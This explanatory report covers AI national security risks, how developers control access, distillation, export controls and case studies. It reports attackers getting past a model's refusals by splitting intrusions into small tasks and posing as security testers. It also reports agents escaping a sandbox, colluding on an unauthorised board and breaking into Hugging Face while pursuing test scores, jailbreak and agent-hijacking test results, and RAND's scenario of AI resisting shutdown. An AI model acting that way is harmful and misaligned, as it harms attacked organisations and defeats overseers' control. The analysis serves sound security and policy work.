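# National security risks of AI, and how AI companies decide who may have access

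## What a state can gain from an AI model, and who controls access

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build general-purpose AI models that can write text and software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. An intelligence service or an army can use the same abilities, for example, to break into a foreign network or to sort intercepted messages faster than its analysts could. Who may use a model has therefore become a matter of national security as well as sales, and usually a private company decides first.

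### How a developer makes a model, and where it runs

A model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of differing strength. The numbers that set those strengths are the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set them. In the first stage of training, the network works through billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the connections when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a second stage, the developer rewards the answers it wants and penalises the others, which also teaches the model to refuse requests for help with, for instance, a weapon. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

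Training an AI model produces a set of files containing its weights. Anyone who has these files and suitable computers can run the model without its developer and continue training it. Nearly all the expense is in producing the weights rather than copying them, so a thief who gets the files gets the result of the whole investment.

Most customers never receive a model's weights. They have hosted access, which means the model runs on the developer's or a cloud provider's computers. Customers send it requests through a chat application or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software call the model. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, publishes the weights for anyone to download. A licence may still restrict how people use the model, but no technical barrier enforces those restrictions.

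The two arrangements differ most in whether the safeguards stay in place. Training builds refusals into the model's weights, and separate software filters requests and answers or monitors accounts for suspicious behaviour. Someone who runs the weights on their own machine avoids the filters and monitoring immediately, and can remove the refusals with some further training.

### Three ways to obtain a capability

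The simplest way for a state to gain from an AI model is to buy access to it. A ministry opens an account, or an intelligence officer opens one in another name. The state then gets whatever the model produces on request, such as a translation, a working program, or an analysis of a captured document, but it does not get the model itself. The developer can normally see the requests and answers because they pass through a service it controls. It can also cap the volume, block certain subjects, or reserve some abilities for customers it has checked. However, Bengio and colleagues report that users can sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, and that attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they used to but still at a fairly high rate.

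Hosted access is also the only route that a developer can close, either by shutting an account or by withdrawing a model altogether. Anthropic withdrew two of its models in June 2026 when a US export directive barred foreign persons from using them. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that the company could not screen its users by nationality and so cut off everybody. No developer, however, can take back answers that a customer has already received. A foreign government that relies on a hosted model risks losing access in the same way. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, President Macron warned at the June 2026 G7 summit that an America able to "turn off the switch" overnight would hurt both the economies that build on its AI and its own AI companies.

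Distillation lets a developer use hosted access to a strong model to train a model it can keep using. The developer puts a large number of questions to the strong model (the "teacher"), saves the useful answers, and trains another model (the "student") to produce answers like them. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation from November 2026, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples. They used these examples to further train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because the result of one expensive query can be used repeatedly.

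Distillation cannot reproduce the full range of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips, but it can transfer selected skills to a smaller system that costs less to run. It is less clear how much China has gained this way. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also contributed. Reuters did not name any of the three sources, so both accounts deserve some caution.

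A developer can see the requests used for distillation but not the purpose behind them. On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory on distillation. They accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) from US models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop reported that the companies allegedly spread millions of requests across different accounts and platforms. If so, each account may have looked like an ordinary customer's, and each developer saw only the requests that reached its own service. The agencies also acknowledge that distillation is a legitimate research technique, as Intelligence Community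 News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* notes, so a developer cannot assume that every customer who collects answers in bulk is stealing. A developer can slow or close the accounts it catches, but it cannot control a student model that someone trains on the answers already collected.

A state can also gain access by holding the model's weights itself. It can steal them, by intrusion or through an insider, or download an open-weight model. It can then use the model's full capabilities on its own computers. The developer cannot see or limit this use or recall the copy, and if it later fixes a fault, the state's copy may not receive the fix. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because a competent spy service would not announce its success. Bengio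 and colleagues also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

A state that steals a large model still needs chips, electricity and engineers to run it at scale, so controls on hardware can still limit what it gains. The US Commerce Department tightened those controls in November 2026 with an interim rule on sales of AI chips to third-party data centres abroad (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A stolen model also loses value quickly. National Law Review reports that in July 2026 US government evaluators found GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, about level overall with an American model released some six months earlier. A state that can wait may get much of what it would otherwise have to steal for free, as long as developers keep publishing models of that quality.

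### Why the same ability serves repair and attack

A dual-use technology can be used for beneficial or harmful ends. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains a US executive order on frontier models and compares these models, as dual-use technologies, to sensors, lasers and avionics. States already coordinate their export controls on such goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement.

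Information about a software flaw can help both defenders and attackers. Suppose a model reads the code of a mail server and finds that the program copies incoming messages into memory without first checking their length. The model confirms the flaw by crashing the server with an overlong message. The server's maintainers need that message to find the faulty line. An intruder needs it too, but must then turn the crash into a way to run his own commands. Penetration testers, whom organisations hire to attack their systems and report what gets through, take that last step legitimately. After the maintainers write a fix, every server that has not installed it remains vulnerable to anyone who knows of the flaw.

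A developer often cannot judge from the wording of a request whether to answer it, and has to ask who is making it and why. Anthropic acted on that reasoning in April 2026 with its model Claude Mythos Preview, which had reportedly found flaws in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades. According to Mondaq's *License To Model*, Anthropic gave the model to a few dozen security vendors, large technology companies and the US government, but did not release it to the public.

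### The company's decisions and its tools

A company that develops a frontier model must first decide what to build and what to test for. It can remove some material, such as virology papers, from the training data and measure dangerous abilities before release. It must also decide whether to restrict the weights to a few employees, share them with a cloud company under contract, or release them publicly. This decision affects later ones about access, because the company can't choose who uses the model once anyone can copy the weights.

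If the company keeps the weights, it must decide who may be a customer. Companies usually decide by country, but some also consider ownership. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused firms controlled by owners from China and certain other countries, wherever those firms operate. The company must also decide which capabilities each customer gets, since a hospital does not need the same version of a model as a firm that hunts for software flaws. Finally, it must decide what customers may use the model for. Its own government may be the hardest customer to restrict, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use has shown.

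A company can enforce these rules through contract terms, identity checks, technical safeguards and refusing to sell. Contract terms cost little and cover every customer. OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without permission. But a breach of contract is a private matter, so the company has to discover it and can then close the account or sue. Neither remedy is much of a deterrent to a foreign intelligence service working through a front company. Identity checks help, but a buyer can evade them by using someone else's identity or going through a reseller. Refusing to sell is the strongest of these tools because it requires no proof of wrongdoing, but it costs the company revenue and achieves little if the buyer can find the same ability elsewhere.

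### What only a state can do

A state can make limits on access legally binding even on people who never agreed to them. Through export controls, it can require a licence to supply a technology to a foreign country or person, and punish those who supply it without one. In its June 2026 directive to Anthropic, the US Commerce Department treated access to a hosted model as itself an export, which Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls a novel reading of the law. A state can also use criminal law. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump told the Justice Department to prioritise prosecuting cybercrime committed with the help of AI.

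As a buyer, a government can exclude a supplier from public contracts. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic in March 2026, and a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion in September under one of the two statutes involved (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). The case was still open in November, when the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

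Governments also hold classified intelligence, and Bengio and colleagues point out that AI developers lack this information about threats. The gap matters because a developer can read the traffic on its own service but may not know that a front company is behind an account. An intelligence agency may know about the company but never see the traffic. The US government has begun to offer developers some of what it has. The June order calls for a classified process to measure the cyber abilities of new models and for a voluntary review, with a 30-day window, before developers release them to other trusted partners. A presidential memorandum three days later told defence and intelligence agencies to work with companies on security, and Homeland Security News Wire notes that this help includes vetting the companies' staff.

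People disagree about how much further the state should go. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. The case is serious because companies have no police powers or spies. The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary scheme has gaps if major developers stay out of it, but that federal systems that collect sensitive details about many models become targets themselves. Outsiders also had little information for judging the scheme. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the administration had still not published its framework in mid-October, and it was unclear which models the framework covered.

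### Timeline, September 2025 to December 2026

- September 2025: Anthropic begins to refuse firms under majority ownership from China and other countries it does not serve.
- 3 March 2026: The US Secretary of War bars Anthropic's products from Pentagon contracts.
- April 2026: Anthropic releases Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations only.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which calls for voluntary review of frontier models.
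- 12 June 2026: The Commerce Department requires a licence for foreign access to two Anthropic models, and lifts the controls on 30 June.
- 8 September 2026: The NSA, the FBI and CISA accuse six Chinese companies of distilling US models.
- 25 September 2026: A federal appeals court upholds the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic.
- 18 November 2026: The US government asks the full appeals court not to rehear the case.

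## Listing the national security risks

A useful list of national security risks needs a rule for what to leave out, because a developer can think of hundreds of ways its model might do harm. If the developer calls all of them national security risks, the label doesn't help it decide which customers to refuse, and a government can use the same label to justify almost any control.

### A test for what belongs on the list

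A workable test is that a risk belongs on the list only if it meets two conditions. First, the harm would seriously weaken a state's ability to defend itself or to govern, or would expose many people to organised violence or coercion. Second, the usual remedies, such as repairs, insurance, lawsuits and ordinary policing, would fail to contain it.

Most accidents fail this test. If a hospital's model recommends the wrong dose, patients may die, but the hospital and its regulators can find the fault and correct it. Most commercial losses fail too, since a firm that loses sales to a copied chatbot can sue. Lost economic advantage is harder to exclude, because a richer country can pay for a larger army, but that reasoning would make every lost export order a national security threat. Anyone who lists an economic loss should have to name the defence capability that the country would lose and explain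 how the economic loss would cause this.

The test covers people as well as states because a government that uses AI to hunt its critics may make itself more secure, so a test that covered only states would miss the harm. This harm belongs on a list of national security risks, although some would call it a human rights problem and list it elsewhere. Security services carry out this hunting, often pursuing exiles in other countries, and a company deciding whether to sell to such a service has to weigh this harm along with the others.

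Extortion by criminals is hard to classify as a national security risk. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment, used Anthropic's Claude models to break into companies. They reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records at an airline, and claimed they could control the current of electric-vehicle chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers.

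The ransom demands fail the test because extortion is a crime that police and companies already handle. The passenger records could pass if a foreign intelligence service bought them to trace officials' journeys. The chargers could pass if the criminals' claim was true and they could switch enough chargers on or off at once to disrupt the electricity supply. Because a single break-in can involve an ordinary crime and two possible security risks, it makes more sense to list the paths from an actor to a harm than to list incidents.

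### Eight entries

Each entry below gives the actor, the route of access, the harm, the evidence and who is able to act. "China could misuse AI" would give only the actor. From a fuller description, such as "A foreign espionage group uses hosted accounts to rebuild its malware each time antivirus software detects it", the developer learns what to look for and everyone else learns that the developer can see it. Listing who is able to act also keeps a company from promising to reduce a risk that only governments can reduce.

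| Risk | Actor | Route of access | Harm | Evidence | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile use of a hosted model | Foreign intelligence services and their contractors; some criminals | Accounts in false names, resellers, stolen access keys | Faster and wider spying and intrusion | Documented cases; the model's contribution is disputed | Developers close accounts; agencies identify the people behind them; targets repair their systems |
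| A rival state obtains the model | States and companies that work with them | Theft of weights, distillation, open-weight downloads | Lasting use that the developer cannot monitor or stop | US accusations of distillation; no confirmed public theft of weights as of December 2025 | Developers protect weights and watch traffic; states prosecute and control chips |
| Help with cyber, biological or chemical weapons | States, terrorist groups, individuals | Hosted access or open weights | Mass casualties or disabled infrastructure | Mainly tests and blocked attempts | Developers, sellers of dangerous materials, health and security agencies |
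| Reliance on a foreign model or supplier | The supplier or its government; outsiders who exploit a weak model | Ordinary purchase or download | Hijacked software, slanted answers, sudden loss of service | Government tests; one withdrawal of service in June 2026 | Buyers, procurement offices, standards bodies |
| A supplier's limits obstruct its own military | A domestic developer | Contract terms and refusals trained into the model | A capability missing or delayed when forces need it | The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon | The two parties to the contract, legislators, courts |
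| AI agents act outside their authorised scope | No human attacker; a developer or user who set the agents to work | Tools and network access given to the agents | Break-ins that a victim may take for a foreign attack | Documented incidents in 2026 | Developers and users; network operators |
| Shifts in military balance make war likelier | Rival states | Military adoption of AI, or fear of it | Sabotage, pre-emptive attack, an arms race | Argument and historical comparison | Governments, mainly by agreement with rivals |
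| A state abuses AI against its own people | Governments and surveillance contractors | Hosted accounts, open weights, models built at home | Mass monitoring and persecution, including of exiles | Documented operations linked to several states | Developers, courts, legislators, countries that host exiles |

The weapons entry shows why the evidence column needs care. According to an Associated Press report carried by WDBO, Anthropic blocked research that could have led to biological weapons. This is evidence that someone tried, but it gives little indication of whether the model would have helped them succeed.

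### What published lists leave out

The best-known list in this field comes from RAND, an American policy research organisation. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd published it in February 2025, and Mitre presented it to a Senate subcommittee the next month in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). The list concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above the human level across a wide range of mental tasks. Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of human programmers.

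RAND's five problems are these:

- **Wonder weapons.** AGI might suddenly give one state a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack so complete that the victim cannot strike back.
- **Systemic shifts.** It might change what wins wars, for instance by favouring forces that search over forces that hide. Mitre notes that adopting a technology well has historically mattered more than inventing it first.
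- **Empowered nonexperts.** A model might act as a "malicious mentor" and take an untrained person through the steps of making a dangerous weapon. Mitre concedes that knowing how to build a weapon is different from building it.
- **Artificial entities.** An AGI might act with enough independence to count as an actor in its own right, and in the extreme might resist people's attempts to turn it off.
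- **Instability.** The race to build AGI might itself provoke a conflict, because states will act on what they believe a rival can do.

The list works well for a defence ministry thinking about a future technology, but it barely covers how anyone gets hold of a model. Proliferation appears only as one consequence of a wonder weapon. The list has no entry for dependence on a foreign supplier, for a domestic supplier that refuses a military use, or for a government that turns AI on its own citizens. In a recorded version of the testimony, Mitre does say that one challenge is that government is not developing the technology. He concludes that officials should learn about it, experiment with it and plan for emergencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese lead. He does not discuss what happens when a company and the government disagree.

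NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of remarks by Mitre, warns that progress on one problem can worsen another. This applies to any list of such risks. To take an example from the table, a developer that forbids mass surveillance in its contracts makes it harder for a government to abuse AI at home, but the same clause may create the obstruction that worries a defence ministry.

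The *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio and colleagues has a wider audience and groups risks by cause into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. Malicious use includes cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and manipulation, while malfunctions include loss of control. The third group includes effects on jobs and on people's autonomy, most of which would fail the test above. Grouping risks by cause is useful to scientists but less useful for deciding who may be a customer, because the report has no separate category for reliance on a foreign supplier, a supplier's refusal to serve its own country's military, or a war over a lead in AI.

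US policy documents start from what agencies have been told to do. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, treats AI as a strategic asset and a means of attack. It sorts models by their cyber abilities, so a model that would be very useful to a weapons biologist could fall outside its review. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as continuing a shift away from AI safety, such as building human values into models, and towards protecting AI from outside threats. The presidential memorandum that followed calls for the most advanced models to be "broadly available to national security professionals" and for systems to be steerable and controllable. Under that memorandum, a supplier's refusal and an agent that exceeds its instructions both matter because they hinder adoption.

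The administration's AI Action Plan adds foreign models to the government's concerns. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the plan makes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, responsible for assessing the adoption of foreign AI, possible security flaws and "malign foreign influence". CAISI is also responsible for assessing the state of international competition, where security becomes harder to separate from economic advantage. As the Congressional Research Service describes them, the order and the memorandum do not list abuse by the US government itself as a security risk. This omission is unsurprising in documents that a government writes for its own agencies, but it gives a company good reason not to copy its own list of risks from them.

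### Espionage through hosted accounts

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to break into computer networks. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and attributed it to the Chinese state. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology corporations, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

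The operators had built software that divided an attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and handed them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing a client's defences. A real penetration tester would have said much the same, so the requests contained little evidence of an attack.

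Claude then did most of the routine work. In one example from the report, it scanned a target, found a flaw, wrote code to exploit it and checked that the code would work. These and the later steps took one to four hours. A human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. Later in a campaign, Claude would spend two to six hours copying a database and sorting its contents by intelligence value, and the operator would spend five to twenty minutes deciding what to take. People chose the targets and approved each escalation. Anthropic estimates, from the pace and volume of requests, that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

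The model was also unreliable. Its results included passwords that did not work and public information presented as a discovery, so the operators had to check its output. Anthropic regards these errors as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The company spent ten days mapping the operation, closing accounts as it found them and notifying the victims.

Several security specialists doubted parts of this account. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the researcher Daniel Card called it a marketing stunt, and Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as server addresses that help other defenders look for the same intruder. Dan Tentler, who founded the security firm Phobos Group, asked why the model did nearly everything the attackers wanted when it gives other users refusals and invented answers. The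 Stack reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator alarmed by the report that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him. LeCun meant that large AI companies would gain from rules that burdened their competitors.

These objections weaken Anthropic's claims about autonomy and novelty more than its claim that the campaign took place. Claude's 80 to 90 per cent share of the work does not measure uplift. The group relied mostly on open-source testing tools, which a skilled team could have run without Claude, though more slowly. Without indicators, outsiders could not check the attribution to China. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a public catalogue of hacking methods, refers more cautiously to a "likely China nexus" actor, but its description closely follows Anthropic's, so it gives little independent support.

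Anthropic's September 2026 report supplies better evidence. This time it names the malware, used by a Russian espionage group it calls GTG-20006, and gives indicators of compromise. Anthropic considers the group's methods consistent with those of a group that other investigators call Midnight Blizzard. The group had AI agents watch whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents altered and rebuilt the program until the product no longer recognised it. Defenders have long relied on detection to make spies spend time and money on new tools. Anthropic argues that this loop could, "at least in theory", shift that burden back to the defenders.

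The group's targets included more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It stole the development software for a drone's vision system and then spent several days working out how the system was built. It also compromised at least three companies that run hotel WiFi, to send malware to guests with ties to Ukraine. Microsoft had described the hotel method in a July 2026 report, which partly corroborates the case. The evidence that the group used Claude comes only from Anthropic, and probably must, because only the developer can see the requests.

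Nobody outside the companies knows how common such operations are. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but that figure leaves out any misuse it didn't detect. The company also says the cases in its September report are the most notable ones, not typical ones. These cases are good evidence that states use hosted models to spy, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often this happens.

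### What government tests found in Chinese models

Relying on a foreign model is a security risk even if no one breaks in, because a buyer who installs the model and connects it to email and company files takes on whatever weaknesses it has. CAISI has tested several Chinese models for these weaknesses since 2025, and its results have changed a good deal.

One of its tests covers agent hijacking. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, reading emails or websites as it goes. CAISI defines hijacking as an attacker hiding instructions in that material to make the agent do something harmful, such as sending the user's private data to the attacker. Other tests use jailbreaks, which are requests worded to make the model answer something it would normally refuse.

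In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four US models on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow hidden instructions as agents built on leading US models. In a simulated office, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the US models.

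CAISI also measured how often answers agreed with inaccurate or misleading claims of the Chinese Communist Party. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, on one dataset, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with such claims in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the US models. The gap between the languages was wider for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which CAISI tested with a larger set of questions. It agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English, so a ministry that checked the model only in English would have missed most of the slant.

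NIST's announcement of the DeepSeek results mixed security findings with commercial ones. NIST reported that one US model cost 35 per cent less to run for similar performance, and quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates". Price and market position do not meet the test for a security risk, but the hijacking result can if the hijacked agent works inside a government office or a power company.

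By July 2026, the security results were more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, succeeded against the model. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not as long as the closed American ones. It refused most of 30 requests with a plainly malicious cyber purpose, but none of ten tasks that required it to develop working attack code and stated no bad intent.

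So a weakness in DeepSeek's 2025 models was not a weakness of Chinese models in general. An article in Just Security proposes that the US government and American developers write standards for trustworthy models, covering hijacking, hidden backdoors and ideological slant. Such a standard is better than a rule based on nationality alone, because a foreign developer could meet it and an American one could fail. The article also says that, on the evidence to date, no Chinese model would come close to passing, but after GLM-5.2 that prediction looks too confident, at least for hijacking. Refusals can be removed from American open-weight models too, so that weakness is not specific to Chinese ones.

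CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, while it tested the closed US models with their developers' external filters switched on for the security and safeguard tests. This comparison is fair to a buyer choosing between the products as they come, but it does not show which company trained its model better. CAISI never queried Z.ai's hosted service, so the tests also do not show what Z.ai does with that service's customer data.

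CAISI estimates how far Chinese models lag behind American ones with a method borrowed from school exams, treating each model as a student and each task as a question. Every model has an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability p = σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at about 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 1,260. Since every 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a given task, GPT-5.5's odds are more than 12 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

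CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best US models on this scale. The gap appeared to be about two months on the tests DeepSeek chose to report. Although CAISI is part of a government with a stake in the AI competition, its estimate deserves more weight because it fixed its tests in advance and included some that no developer could have trained on.

A model that lags behind the best ones can still be dangerous. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on an attack against a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.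 The network had no active defenders, so the result applies more to small, badly protected companies than to a defence ministry. Still, the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying, and Moonshot was about to publish its weights.

CAISI can publish such findings but cannot require anyone to act on them. Just Security points out that CAISI's parent body, NIST, has no power to make its guidelines binding. Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) complained to the Commerce Department in August that CAISI had no leader.

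### Agents that go beyond their instructions

Khanna's letter also quotes a researcher who found that Kimi K3 lacked guardrails against "escaping the sandbox", the closed environment in which testers run a model. By then, agents from the American developer OpenAI had escaped a sandbox during a test of cyber abilities and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July 2026.

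METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, investigated the attack on Hugging Face in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. No one had told them to attack, and no foreign power was involved.

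By the test set out above, the break-in was an accident whose victim was a company. The delay in identifying its source is more worrying. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. If the victim had been a foreign defence ministry, its analysts would have had days to conclude that the United States was attacking them.

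*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that OpenAI agents had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said in September that it would pause training and other work in which its most capable models use tools, until it had more safeguards. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026).

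These cases are stronger evidence than most of the evidence for RAND's "artificial entities" risk, because they happened on real networks and the developers admitted them. But they don't show a model pursuing power for itself. The Hugging Face agents apparently pursued a narrow aim, a test score, by means their developer had not foreseen. OpenAI could stop them because it controlled the computers they ran on. If the same thing happened with an open-weight model, the only person able to stop the agents might be whoever had started them.

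### Surveillance of a state's own people

Before AI, the expense of paying people to read messages limited how many people a government could watch. Anthropic's September 2026 report suggests that this limit is weakening. In China, a unit that gathers intelligence on religious affairs had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. In Iran, a unit used Claude to go through hundreds of thousands of social media posts and selected 39 opposition accounts to monitor.

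AI can also replace the engineers who build such systems. One consultant working for Mali's security authorities used Claude to design a platform for intercepting communications on all of the country's mobile networks. The intercepted messages never passed through the model, so an AI company looking for surveillance would have had to recognise it from the software's design, which might have resembled an ordinary telecommunications project.

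Some of these operations cross borders. An operator whose aims matched those of Chinese state security used Claude to find and recruit informants among people close to Uyghur fighters in Syria. The operator knew no Arabic, so Claude translated the conversations live. The operator also picked out people with relatives still in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live, presumably because police there could put pressure on the families. Claude refused some requests, including several for covert interrogation. Anthropic believes, with low confidence, that a contractor ran the operation.

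All of this comes from what one company saw on its own service, and that company wrote the rules these users broke. It cannot see what the same agencies do with Chinese models or with open-weight models on their own computers. Closing the accounts may do little more than make surveillance harder for a government that has other models available. Democratic governments can also buy these tools, and the limits a developer sets on its own government's surveillance are now among the most bitterly disputed terms in its contracts.

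### Why a lead in AI could make war likelier

The remaining risk is that a state may act pre-emptively, even if nobody misuses a model, because it believes a rival will soon have an AI system able to disable its defences. Mitre compares this to the Cold War, when each side feared that the other would misread its intentions, and he argues that beliefs about AGI could matter as much as the technology. The two estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro show how wrong such beliefs could be. A government would have thought its rival was two months behind if it accepted DeepSeek's own tests, and eight months behind if it accepted CAISI's.

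*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that this fear could be a source of stability. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state with sole control of a vastly superior AI could dominate all the others, and that a state that lost control of one could endanger everybody. Rivals therefore have strong reasons to stop such a project, and they have ways to do it, from covert cyberattacks on a training run to missile strikes on a data centre. If every major power knows that the others would sabotage a bid for dominance, none should expect its own bid to succeed.

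The three call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They say the AI powers are already in it, and they want governments to make it more stable, for example by stating clearly what would provoke an attack and by building data centres far from cities.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND question the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to attack to stop a rival from completing an AI project. A preventive strike has to come early and rely on incomplete intelligence, and the victim may see it as an unprovoked act of war. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold raises the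 related objection that progress towards superintelligence may not be visible in the way a missile launch is. A breakthrough in training methods might not require any new buildings for a rival to observe.

For MAIM to keep the peace, sabotage would have to be effective enough to deter and limited enough not to start a war. No one has tested either condition. A defender of MAIM can reply that deterrence has always had to work with blurred thresholds, and that states would consider sabotage whether or not anyone gave it a name. That is a fair description of how states might behave, but a weaker reason to expect peace. The evidence on Chinese models makes the problem harder, because a state whose rival is only months behind has little time to notice a breakthrough, agree on what it means and decide whether to respond.

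An AI company can do little to reduce this risk by choosing its customers. It can avoid exaggerating what its models can do and protect them well enough that a rival does not expect to steal them. Refusing to sell to the rival may add to its fear if it concludes that the lead is about to become permanent. Only governments can agree on inspections or which acts of sabotage they would treat as war.

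## Judging whether a model is dangerous before the evidence is complete

Once a developer has listed the risks, it has to decide whether a particular model makes any of them worse, usually before the evidence is complete. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Models improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave people open to serious harm. A company about to release a model faces a similar dilemma.

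### From a threat to a decision

Most leading developers now follow a written procedure. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a useful example because it sets out each step.

The company begins by choosing a threat specific enough to test. Biology as a whole is too broad, so testers might examine whether a person with some technical training could use the model to make a known pathogen. OpenAI tracks a threat closely only if it can trace a causal path to severe harm and measure the abilities involved. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most espionage, such as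 the theft of a drone's vision software, falls below that threshold, so a company that relies on such a framework needs other rules for dealing with spies.

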